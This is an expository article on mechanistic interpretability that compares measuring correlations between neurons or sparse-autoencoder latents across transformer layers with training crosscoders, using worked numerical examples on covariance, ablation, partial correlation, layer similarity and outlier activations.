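# Co-activation across layers of neural networks: measuring correlations or learning crosscoders

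## Neurons, features and the residual stream

Co-activation means that two units of a neural network are active on the same piece of input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations, record co-activation to learn which parts of a network work together. This is fairly easy when both units are in the same layer. Across layers there are many more possible pairs, and many of them are active together only because the network has carried information forward unchanged. Since late 2024, many researchers have instead trained crosscoders, which learn a single dictionary of features over several layers at once and so match features across layers during training.

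### What a layer adds

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. The list has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

The vector at each token position then goes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first moves information between positions. At the word "it", for example, attention can bring in information about a noun earlier in the sentence. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones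 into zero. The results are the activations of the block's neurons. A second matrix brings the list back to the original length.

Neither attention nor the MLP block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that for layer l

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + (what layer l adds)

and the vector at any depth equals the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it.

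Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. The same paper reports hints that some neurons and attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) do this. Information that stays in the stream can make units in different layers co-activate. If layer 3 adds the information that a word is a place name, the stream may still hold it at layer 10, and units in both layers will then respond to the same tokens.

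The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions, and the remaining layers contain as many again. *Talking Heads* analyses a mechanism in two language models that represents features in small subspaces of the stream, from which later layers read them. One such subspace in GPT-2 has only three dimensions.

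### Why single neurons are poor units

A neuron often has no single meaning, although it is the obvious thing to record. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which the neurons of a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If two neurons with four meanings each are correlated, any of sixteen pairs of meanings could explain the correlation.

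The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in its activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three, but when they were rarely active, it stored extra features in directions that were no longer at right angles.

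Three features in a plane show how a network can benefit from representing more features than it has dimensions. Suppose their directions are 120 degrees apart, and we read each feature by projecting the vector onto its direction. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU correctly sets the last two to zero. If the first two are both active with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both active features appear half as strong as they are. But two independent features that are each active on one token in a thousand are active together on only one token in a million, so this error is rare.

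Barez, Wu and colleagues note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron, either on or off, and four features, exactly one of which is present at a time. Each feature calls for a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for the first feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it turns on for either of the first two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron.

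### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that need not line up with neurons, researchers have to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that they train for this purpose on the activations at one place in a model, say the residual stream after layer 6. It has a dictionary of entries, or latents, and usually many more of them than the activation vector has dimensions. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list f of latent activations, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

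f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

E is the encoder matrix, b and c are offsets, and dᵢ is the decoder vector of latent i, the direction for which that latent stands. Training adjusts all of them to make this loss small on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the latent activations. Designers usually fix the length of the decoder vectors at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latent activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to match, without making the SAE any sparser.

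The three directions from the last example can serve as a dictionary of three latents in a plane: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). For simplicity let the encoder use the same directions, with b = 0, every entry of c equal to −0.1, and λ = 0.2. The activation vector is x = (2.1, 0.1). Encoding gives:

- latent 1: 2.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.1 = 2.0
- latent 2: 2.1 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.87 − 0.1 = −1.06, which ReLU turns into 0
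- latent 3: 2.1 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × (−0.87) − 0.1 = −1.24, which ReLU turns into 0

Decoding gives 2.0 × (1, 0) = (2, 0). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, the penalty is 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.40, and the loss is 0.42. Setting latent 1 to 2.16 and latent 2 to 0.12 would reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the penalty alone would be 0.45. Training therefore leads to one active latent and a small error. The penalty also keeps latent 1 at 2.0, slightly below the vector's 2.1 in that direction. Barez and colleagues describe newer designs that avoid this shrinkage, for instance by keeping only the k largest latents and dropping the penalty.

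Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of this kind on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail and found that the latents came closer to having one meaning each than the neurons did. Larger models need a dictionary at every layer. Gemma-2-2B, a small model by current standards, has 239,616 MLP neurons. For its SAE experiments, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the SAE at each layer with an L0, the average number of latents active on a token, closest to 100. It adds back what the latents fail to reconstruct as an error vector, so that the model's outputs stay the same.

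The features in a dictionary also depend partly on chance during training. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting values often share fewer than half their features. The latents of two layers come from two such training runs, so the correlations between them also depend partly on chance.

Some analyses may not need a learned dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that could account for its choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP block, after the second matrix, to represent the neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead gave sets about a hundred times smaller. With a better way of scoring each unit's contribution, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference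 almost perfectly, and the sets of neurons were then as small as the sets of SAE latents. This corrects the view that neurons are useless for analysis. But a small set of neurons can account for a narrow task without each neuron having one meaning, and a correlation between two neurons over a whole corpus remains ambiguous.

### Covariance, Pearson correlation and Jaccard overlap

Suppose unit A, in one layer, responds to Baltic countries, and unit B, in the next layer, responds to anything Estonian. The table gives invented activations for a six-token sentence. Both units have a mean activation of 1.

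| Token | A | B | A − mean | B − mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| joined | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Latvia | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| in | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Tallinn | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| yesterday | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Covariance is the average of the products in the last column, 6/6 = 1. It is positive when the two units tend to be above their means on the same tokens. Its size depends on the units' scales, so doubling every activation of B would double it to 2.

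Pearson correlation removes the scale by dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, here 1.53 and 1.41. The result here is 0.46, on a scale that always runs from −1 to 1.

Jaccard overlap ignores how strongly the units activate. It is the number of tokens on which both units are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. Both are active on "Estonia", and at least one is active on "Estonia", "Latvia" and "Tallinn", so the overlap is 1/3. Computing it requires a rule for what counts as active. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) counted a latent as active when it reached at least 20% of its highest activation in the data.

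The choice of measure matters more when units are inactive most of the time, as SAE latents are. Adding 594 tokens on which neither A nor B is active lowers the covariance to 0.02 and raises the Pearson correlation to 0.63, while the Jaccard overlap stays at 1/3.

### Firing together and causing

The numbers in the table are consistent with at least two explanations of why A and B are both active on "Estonia". B may depend on A's output, which it receives through the residual stream. Or A and B may each read the word's embedding from the stream, in which case B would be just as active without A.

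Ablation can separate them. The experimenter sets A to zero, reruns the model with no other change, and compares B's activation with its earlier value. If B drops from 3 to 1 on "Estonia", A was contributing to it. Balcells and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, with an SAE at each layer. They encoded the residual stream at one layer, set a single latent to zero, decoded the result, added back the part of the vector that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and passed the sum to the next layer. For each pair of adjacent layers, they sampled ten latent pairs from each of ten similarity bands. The average effect of ablation rose with similarity under every measure they tried, though least clearly with Jaccard. They concluded that the measures are at least weak indicators of causal effect.

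A null result is harder to interpret than a positive one. If either of two latents is enough to activate a third, removing only one changes nothing, even though it is a real cause. Setting an activation to zero is also questionable, since it may put the model into a state it never reaches on ordinary text. For this reason, Arora and colleagues mostly used mean ablation, which sets a unit to its average activation over a dataset.

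### The question

Dictionaries learned over several layers may replace the analysis of correlations, or they may shift its difficulties elsewhere. One view is that correlations should be measured directly. Balcells and colleagues did this because the measures take little compute and describe relations over a whole corpus, whereas a causal analysis of a single prompt covers only that prompt.

The second answer is that learning dictionaries works better than measuring correlations. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) say that one could in theory train an SAE for each layer and then group the latents that activate alike. They expect the randomness of SAE training to make this difficult in practice, and write that crosscoders "bake in" the grouping during training. Other researchers trace influence through the weights using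 transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict an MLP block's output from its input.

The third answer, that the difficulties only move, is pieced together from the findings of separate critics, who examined different faults and do not all reach the same conclusion. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers at a time. By the usual measure, the length of a latent's decoder vector at each layer, the latents spread over more than seven of the eight. But when the researchers blanked out one layer's input at a time, they found that the latents' activations depended on about two layers. They propose a better crosscoder, not a return to tables of correlations. Lindsey and colleagues, who invented crosscoders, also caution that the causal account a crosscoder gives probably differs from what happens in the model.

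## Why correlations across layers are costly and hard to interpret

Measuring correlations requires no training, but the number of pairs grows quickly with depth. A layer of n units has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about n²/2 when n is large, so L layers have about L·n²/2 pairs within layers. If the two units can come from any layer, the L·n units form about (L·n)²/2 pairs, which is L times as many.

GPT-2 small has 3,072 MLP neurons in each of its 12 layers. The right-hand column of the table assumes an SAE with 24,576 latents at each layer, which is 32 per dimension of the residual stream.

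| Pairs in GPT-2 small | Neurons | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Within layers | 56.6 million | 3.6 billion |
| Between adjacent layers | 104 million | 6.6 billion |
| Between any two different layers | 623 million | 39.9 billion |
| All pairs | 679 million | 43.5 billion |

At four bytes per pair, the full table takes 2.7 gigabytes for neurons and 174 gigabytes for latents. In larger models, the table for neurons alone can also exceed 100 gigabytes. Gemma-2-2B has 239,616 neurons, which make 28.7 billion pairs and a table of about 115 gigabytes.

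Computing time is a separate problem, and it is worse for neurons than for latents. GPT-2 uses a smooth relative of ReLU that gives nearly every neuron a nonzero activation on every token, so a program has to multiply every pair on every token. A standard transformer whose stream has d dimensions has about 12d² weights per layer, and running it takes roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, or 12d²L for L layers. Multiplying every pair of its 4dL neurons takes (4dL)²/2 = 8d²L² multiplications, which is 2L/3 times as many as running the model. That is 8 times as many in GPT-2 small and 53 times as many in an 80-layer model. With latents, the program only has to multiply pairs of active ones. If 64 are active in each of 12 layers, a token needs about 295,000 products, which is negligible, so the main problem for latents is storage.

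In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) did a calculation of this size. They compared neurons between models, not between layers, but the pairs are counted the same way. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so comparing one copy of the model with four others that had different random starting values gives 38.7 billion pairs. They measured the correlations over 100 million tokens. They describe the amount of computation as an obstacle to studying larger models, and suggest computing correlations only between adjacent layers.

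Comparing only adjacent layers keeps one sixth of the cross-layer pairs in a 12-layer model, and Balcells and colleagues did this in their work on GPT-2. It can miss important connections, though. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the later layer's output changed. The layers that built on each other were not always close together. Some effects also passed through attention to later tokens. Same-token co-activation misses these effects, and pairing each unit with units at the previous hundred positions would multiply the number of pairs by about a hundred.

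### Accumulating sums over a corpus

Nobody has to store the activations themselves. A program can read the corpus in batches and keep only running totals: the number of tokens N, the sums Σa and Σa² for each unit, and Σab for each pair. At the end,

covariance = Σab/N − (Σa/N)(Σb/N)

For the two units in the Estonian example, only "Estonia" contributes to Σab, adding 4 × 3 = 12. The covariance is 12/6 − 1 × 1 = 1, as before. Memory use depends on the number of pairs, not the length of the corpus.

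The formula can fail when a unit's mean is large compared with its variation. If a unit averages 3,000 with a variance of 1, the program subtracts 9,000,000 from 9,000,001. At that size, the usual four-byte format can only store whole numbers, so the rounding error can be as large as the variance itself. Subtracting a rough estimate of the mean from every activation beforehand avoids this.

Processing more tokens doesn't take more memory, but measuring correlations between rare features requires many tokens. Suppose two latents are each active on one token in 10,000. In a sample of a million tokens, each is active about 100 times. If one is active on half the tokens where the other is, they will co-activate about 50 times, and the association is obvious. If they are independent, the expected number of co-activations is 0.01, so the sample is too small to distinguish independence from a tenfold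 excess over chance or from a tendency to avoid each other. Raising that expected number to even ten would take a billion tokens.

With so many pairs, some latents will also co-activate by chance. If all 39.9 billion cross-layer pairs in the table were independent and this rare, about 400 million would co-activate at least once in a million tokens, and about two million at least twice. Chance has a larger effect on the correlations of rarer latents. For example, two latents that are each active only once in the sample have a correlation of 1 if they happen to be active on the same token.

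Researchers therefore set minimum counts or compare against a random baseline. Gurnee and colleagues searched another model for the neuron that correlated most with each neuron. The highest of tens of thousands of correlations can be high by chance, so they subtracted the neuron's highest correlation with random mixtures of the other model's neurons. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons beat this baseline by more than 0.5. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) applies the same method with 5 million tokens, a twentieth of the earlier sample.

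### A feature that persists

More data cannot remove the confusion that persistence causes. Let f be the place-name feature from the earlier example. Unit a in a middle layer and unit b in a later layer both read it, each with some noise of its own:

a = f + noise

b = f + noise

Let f have variance 1 and each noise term variance 0.25, all independent. Each unit then has variance 1.25 and the covariance between them is 1, so their correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.80 even though neither unit influences the other.

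Now suppose a influences b by adding 0.2a to it. The variance of b becomes 1.44 + 0.01 + 0.25 = 1.70, the covariance becomes 1.25, and the correlation becomes 1.25/√(1.25 × 1.70) = 0.86. The influence has changed the correlation by only 0.06. A correlation of 0.86 could equally well arise without any influence if the noise variance were 1/6 instead of 0.25.

Partial correlation is the standard remedy. It predicts a from f and b from f by linear regression, and correlates what the predictions leave over. In terms of the ordinary correlations r,

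partial r = (r_ab − r_af · r_bf) / √((1 − r_af²)(1 − r_bf²))

If a does not influence b, the leftovers are the two independent noise terms, and their partial correlation is 0. If a does influence b, a's leftover is still its own noise, but b's leftover is b's noise plus 0.2 times a's noise, so the partial correlation is 0.05/√(0.25 × 0.26) = 0.20.

| | Correlation | Partial correlation given f |
|---|---|---|
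| No influence | 0.80 | 0 |
| b also receives 0.2a | 0.86 | 0.20 |

### Why conditioning on the feature is no simple cure

The calculation works because we defined f ourselves. In a real model, f is one of an unknown number of features that we are still trying to find. Controlling for a rough measurement of f removes only part of the correlation it causes. Suppose the best available stand-in is an SAE latent g that equals f plus noise of variance 0.25. Then a, b and g all correlate with one another at 0.80. Even with no influence between a and b, their partial correlation given g is (0.80 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64) = 0.44, more than twice what the real influence produced when f was known exactly.

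Conditioning on everything the stream contained before either unit's layer avoids having to name f, but it leaves no variation in a or b. A transformer's internal computation is deterministic, so the stream at the current and all earlier positions fixes every later activation at the current position. The partial correlation is then undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Conditioning on the stream at only the current position leaves some variation, which attention brings in from other positions, but a and b may both depend on that as well.

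The correlations that remain after linear regression on the stream are no more trustworthy than the original ones, because the network is not linear. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, computed the best linear prediction of each MLP block's output from its input in three small models. The predictions explained between 22% and 99.6% of the variance, with both extremes in GPT-2. The unexplained part is nonlinear computation on the same input. Two units that compute similar nonlinear functions of the stream will therefore stay correlated after the regression, even if neither affects the other.

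Fitting the regression by gradient descent can greatly underestimate how much variance it explains. In an early block of GPT-2, Whipp found that a linear layer trained this way explained only about 25% of the variance after 3,000 steps, while the exact solution explained 95%. Training is slow in directions where the inputs vary little, and GPT-2's MLP inputs vary about 30 million times as much in some directions as in others. A researcher who stopped at 3,000 steps would have mistaken most of the stream's influence for independent variation.

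Persistence can also be how a influences b. Suppose a detects place names and writes f to the stream, and b reads f several layers later. Ablating a would stop b from activating. Yet if we condition on f measured just before b's layer, the partial correlation between a and b is 0, just as it is when a has no influence on b. To avoid this, we would have to measure f before a's layer. Even that may not be enough when several layers build up f together, because f is then partly a cause of a and partly its effect.

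Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tried a more limited adjustment and checked it by ablation. They worked with Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model, and trained SAEs on the residual stream after layer 7, on the output of layer 8's MLP block and on the stream after layer 8. They then searched for triples of latents: a state s already in the stream, an update u from the MLP block, and a target whose activation z they wanted to explain. The score of a triple is

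(E[z | s, u] − E[z | s] − E[z | u] + E[z]) / (standard deviation of z)

where E is an average over tokens, restricted to those on which the latents after the bar are active. If the target merely continues the state, and the update occurs independently of the state, the first two terms cancel and so do the last two.

Dropping triples with too few activations or co-activations left 262,735 candidates from 20 million tokens. Removing each update from the MLP output, on tokens where state and update were both active, changed the target by at least two of its standard deviations in 38,125 triples, or 14.5%. So most candidates failed this test, even though the score already accounted for what was in the stream.

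The threshold is somewhat odd because it depends on how often a latent is active. A latent that is active on one token in 10,000, always with strength 1, has a standard deviation over all tokens of 0.01, so a change of 0.02 would count as strong. For a latent that is active half the time, the change would have to be as large as its full activation. The ranking does seem informative. In Gemma-3-4B, Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 candidates, and 40% passed. I expect some of the difference in pass rate to come from the change of model, but the result suggests that activation statistics are better for choosing what to ablate than for replacing ablation.

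### How alike adjacent layers are

How much this confusion matters depends on how much of the stream persists. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) measured how well the best linear map predicts one layer's vectors from those of the layer before. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models they tested scored close to 0.99. The score fell clearly when they subtracted the previous layer's vector and predicted only what the layer had added. They attribute the high scores partly to the small size of each addition. If an addition is a tenth as long as the resulting vector and at right angles to the old one, predicting no change gives an error of 0.1² = 0.01, so the score is 0.99.

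Newer measurements use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which condenses a cross-layer covariance table into one number. CKA sums the squared covariances between the dimensions of one layer and those of another, then divides by the matching quantity for the two layers taken separately, giving a score from 0 to 1. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) computed CKA for sixteen language models on 10,000 passages of text. Adjacent layers scored between 0.86 and 0.99 on average. For six of the models, they also compared the update each layer adds.

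| Model | Layers | CKA of adjacent layers, whole stream | CKA of adjacent layers, updates only | Length of update relative to stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.856 | 0.648 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0.972 | 0.846 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.985 | 0.787 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.37 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.988 | 0.796 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.973 | 0.601 | 0.18 |

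Subtracting the residual stream carried forward between layers lowers the similarity in every model, but a good deal remains. The remaining similarity does not measure influence either, because two neighbouring layers receive almost the same input and their updates may be alike even if the later layer does not use the earlier one's output. The figures also come from vectors averaged over whole passages, so similarity on single tokens may differ.

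Addition alone can produce most of the similarity between layers in the whole stream. Suppose every layer's update has the same covariance matrix Σ and is uncorrelated with all the others. The stream after layer i is a sum of i updates, so its covariance is iΣ. The stream after a later layer j contains the same i updates plus later ones, so the cross-layer covariance is also iΣ. The CKA is then i²/(i × j) = i/j. Even with uncorrelated updates, layers 31 and 32 would score 0.97, and the average over all adjacent pairs in a 32-layer model would be 0.90, not far below the 0.964 measured for Llama-3.1-8B.

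Layers are also similar to each other in untrained models. Gahtan and colleagues summarise the similarity of all pairs of layers as an effective depth, which is 1 if all layers are alike and equals the number of layers if they are all unrelated. Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, has an effective depth of about 1.5, and copies with random weights have 1.1. For Qwen3.5-4B, the trained model has the lower value, 1.1 compared with 1.5 for random weights. High similarity between layers therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to make them work together.

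If persistence causes the similarity, weakening the residual connection should reduce it. *Exploring Transformer Placement in Variational Autoencoders for Tabular Data Generation* (2026) reports the reverse effect in a small model for tabular data, where similarity to a block's input is fairly low after attention and rises markedly once the residual connection adds the input back. Gahtan and colleagues trained a 12-layer model on Shakespeare's text and multiplied the residual stream by a factor γ before each addition, twice per layer. Adjacent layers had a CKA of 0.96 with γ = 1 and still 0.95 with γ = 0.75, although only 56% of the old vector survived a layer at that setting. CKA fell to 0.84 at γ = 0.5 and 0.52 at γ = 0.25, but in both cases the models learned only how common each character is. The experiment supports persistence as a cause, but it doesn't include a working transformer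 with dissimilar layers.

Interventions give the clearest evidence that layers can have similar activations without strongly influencing each other. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and recorded how the contributions of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed later contributions little, though layers in that half mattered as much as others for the model's predictions. Each layer in the second half seems to adjust the prediction largely on its own. These layers also added less relative to the size of the residual stream, except for the last few, and their additions tended to point in the direction the stream already had. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports the same trends in several other model families, with Phi-1 as the main exception to the trend in direction.

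Small additions in the existing direction leave the vector nearly unchanged. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosine similarities above 95% between adjacent layers near the end of the network. So the layers with the most similar states may be among those that depend on each other least. Csordás and colleagues used only ten mathematics problems for most of these measurements, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends to other text.

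High similarity between two whole layers does not show how a particular pair of units is related. The similarity measure CKA stays the same if every vector in a layer is rotated in the same way, but that rotation would change what a unit with fixed weights responds to. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) makes this point about image models, where two layers can have a high CKA and encode different features. Feature directions do drift from layer to layer. Still, the layer-wide figures show that persistence is common enough to be the default explanation for a cross-layer correlation, so ablation or some other test has to rule it out before another explanation is accepted.

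### Outlier dimensions and growing norms

Another problem with raw covariance is that a few dimensions of the residual stream can be far larger than the rest. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes coordinates whose activations are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, occur at a single token position, and are nearly the same for every input. According to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), these massive activations typically arise in early layers and remain in the stream from then on, but without residual connections they largely fail to spread through the network.

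Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 on the first token of every 512-token passage and 0 on all other tokens, in two different layers. Its covariance between the layers is 1,000²/512 − (1,000/512)² ≈ 1,949. For an ordinary coordinate with variance 1 in both layers, the covariance is at most 1. CKA sums the squared covariances, so the outlier contributes about 3.8 million, while 4,096 ordinary coordinates that are identical in both layers and uncorrelated with one another contribute 4,096 in total.

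Pearson correlation removes differences of scale, but the spike still dominates the result. Two coordinates that both jump to 1,000 on the first token have a correlation above 0.999 even if they are unrelated on the other 511 tokens. Leaving out the first token solves this problem, but outlier dimensions respond to other things too. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites earlier findings that these dimensions track token frequency and can dominate cosine similarity. Two units may therefore correlate because both respond to common words.

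The size of the problem varies greatly between models. Gahtan and colleagues found that the first token's vector was up to 310 times the usual length in Llama-3.1-8B, but at most 1.5 times in OLMo-2-7B. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a maximum activation of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. The two Llama results seem to conflict, possibly because the studies sampled different token positions. In models with large activations in the middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90% of the variance in those layers.

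Outliers can also make layers look less alike. When Gahtan and colleagues scaled every token's vector to the same length before averaging, the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B looked more similar. A likely reason is that a spike that appears at one layer makes the later layers differ from the earlier ones. A raw comparison can therefore overstate or understate similarity, depending on whether both layers contain the spike.

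The same coordinates tend to stand out at many depths. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) found that the weights attention uses to write to dimension 1512 of LLaMA-2-7B's residual stream were unusually large in all 32 layers. They measured weights, not activations, but their finding makes it likely that a few dimensions will recur near the top of covariance tables for many pairs of layers.

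The whole stream grows with depth, which adds a bias towards late layers. In the example with unrelated updates, the covariance between a coordinate's values after layer i and a later layer j is proportional to i. It is ten times as large for layers 30 and 31 as for layers 3 and 4, while the correlation rises only from 0.87 to 0.98. The bias affects MLP neurons much less, because the models here rescale the stream to a standard size before each block uses it. It still affects raw stream dimensions and the latents of an SAE trained on the stream without rescaling.

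Sorting the entries of a covariance table by size is a poor way to find what matters for the model's predictions. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that 8 of the 768 directions in a model's activations contained 95% of the variance, but keeping only those 8 raised the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 47 to 3,441.

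## The case for measuring correlations directly

Researchers can measure correlations using SAEs that others have already trained. They only have to run text through the model to get a score for every pair of latents in neighbouring layers, across the whole model. Because each layer keeps its own dictionary, the scores also show at which layer a feature appears, changes or vanishes. Balcells and colleagues worked out most of the method on GPT-2 small, and later researchers have applied versions of it to larger models.

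### Four scores for every pair

Balcells and colleagues used published SAEs with 24,576 latents at each of the 12 layers and 10 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. This produces about 3 trillion activations, so they kept only running totals. They scored every pair of latents in adjacent layers by Pearson correlation, by Jaccard overlap and by two further measures, sufficiency and necessity. Let u be the latent in the earlier layer and d the one in the later layer, and let n count the tokens on which a latent, or both latents, are active:

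- sufficiency = n(u and d) / n(u)
- necessity = n(u and d) / n(d)

Necessity and sufficiency have a direction, unlike correlation and overlap. If u is active on all country names and d only on "Estonia", the necessity is 1, because d is never active without u. The sufficiency is close to 0, because most country names do not activate d.

Storing four scores for each of the 6.6 billion pairs takes about 100 GB. Most scores are close to zero, and the researchers set every score below 0.1 to zero.

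Ten million tokens is a small sample for rare latents. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of pairs co-activated ten times or fewer. When the researchers recomputed the Pearson correlations with 100 million tokens, the scores changed by only 0.00019 on average. This is weak evidence that the high scores are stable, because nearly all pairs score close to zero in both runs, and the average would stay small even if many of the high scores had changed.

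### Features that pass through, appear and disappear

A feature "passes through" to the next layer if some latent there correlates with it at 0.95 or more. Otherwise it "disappears", and a latent with no such partner in the previous layer "appears". A latent for the word "panic" passed through from layer 0 to layer 5, with a correlation of at least 0.97 at each step, but more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in the later layers. Balcells and colleagues suggest that early layers may build up features for later use, after which the model drops them from the residual stream.

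These shares depend heavily on the threshold. An experimenter chose it by looking at pairs of latents with GPT-3.5's descriptions of them, judging whether the two meant the same thing, and adjusting the threshold accordingly. The descriptions are often wrong. For example, one latent labelled "padding or cushioning" actually responds to the words "pad" and "pads". The researchers noticed this error because the latent correlated at 0.99 with one that had an unrelated label. The graph is useful for finding such errors, but the threshold was chosen using these unreliable labels.

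A threshold of 0.95 is also strict. Suppose two rare latents always activate with the same strength, but the later one is active on only 90% of the tokens that activate the earlier one. Their correlation is √0.9 ≈ 0.949, so the feature counts as having disappeared.

A latent may also lack a match because of how the SAEs were trained. The next layer's SAE might have no latent for a feature that is still in the stream, which would leave the feature in the reconstruction error. Balcells and colleagues checked this for latents whose necessity was below 0.4 with every latent in the next layer. On tokens where such a latent was active, they projected the next layer's reconstruction error onto the latent's decoder vector. They found no evidence of the missing features in the error and concluded that these features no longer exist downstream, possibly because they split or merged with others.

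The test cannot distinguish features split by the model from features split by the SAE. Suppose one SAE has a single latent for Estonia and the next has two, one for politics and one for sport, each active on half of the original latent's tokens. Together they can reconstruct the feature perfectly, yet each correlates with the original at only √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Barez and colleagues note that even two SAEs trained on the same activations often share fewer than half their features. A turnover of more than half could therefore arise between two SAEs for the same layer, where the model has changed nothing. Training a second SAE on one layer and counting how many latents have a match at 0.95 would give a baseline for these percentages.

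### Patterns that resemble AND and OR

The two directional scores, necessity and sufficiency, can suggest how a feature arises. Balcells and colleagues searched for latents with exactly two earlier partners at a necessity of 0.999 or more. They found a layer 2 latent for Estonia whose partners in layer 1 respond to the Baltic region and to a group of names that includes Estonian places. They compare this to an AND gate. High sufficiency resembles an OR gate. For example, a latent for organisations with "Life" in their names and another for terms such as "MetLife" and "Half-Life" both lead to a latent for "Life".

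The reasoning behind the AND pattern is that if each partner is active on 99% of the tokens where d is active, both are active on at least 98% of them. But in an AND gate, d must also be active whenever both partners are. If d is a latent for "Estonia", a latent for country names and a latent for capitalised words would both have a necessity of 1, but both are also active on "France", where d is not. Counting how often d is active when both partners are would show whether d meets this condition, and it takes little work for a short list of candidates. The OR pattern needs a similar check, because d may also be active when neither partner is.

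### Finding communities

Larger groups require an algorithm that divides the graph into communities, sets of units with strong links among themselves. Balcells and colleagues used two, Louvain and its successor Leiden. A common objective for both is modularity, which adds up the following quantity over all pairs of units i and j in the same community:

wᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m

Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between i and j, kᵢ is the total strength of i's links, and m is the total strength of all links in the graph. The second term is the pair's average link strength in a random graph with the same totals.

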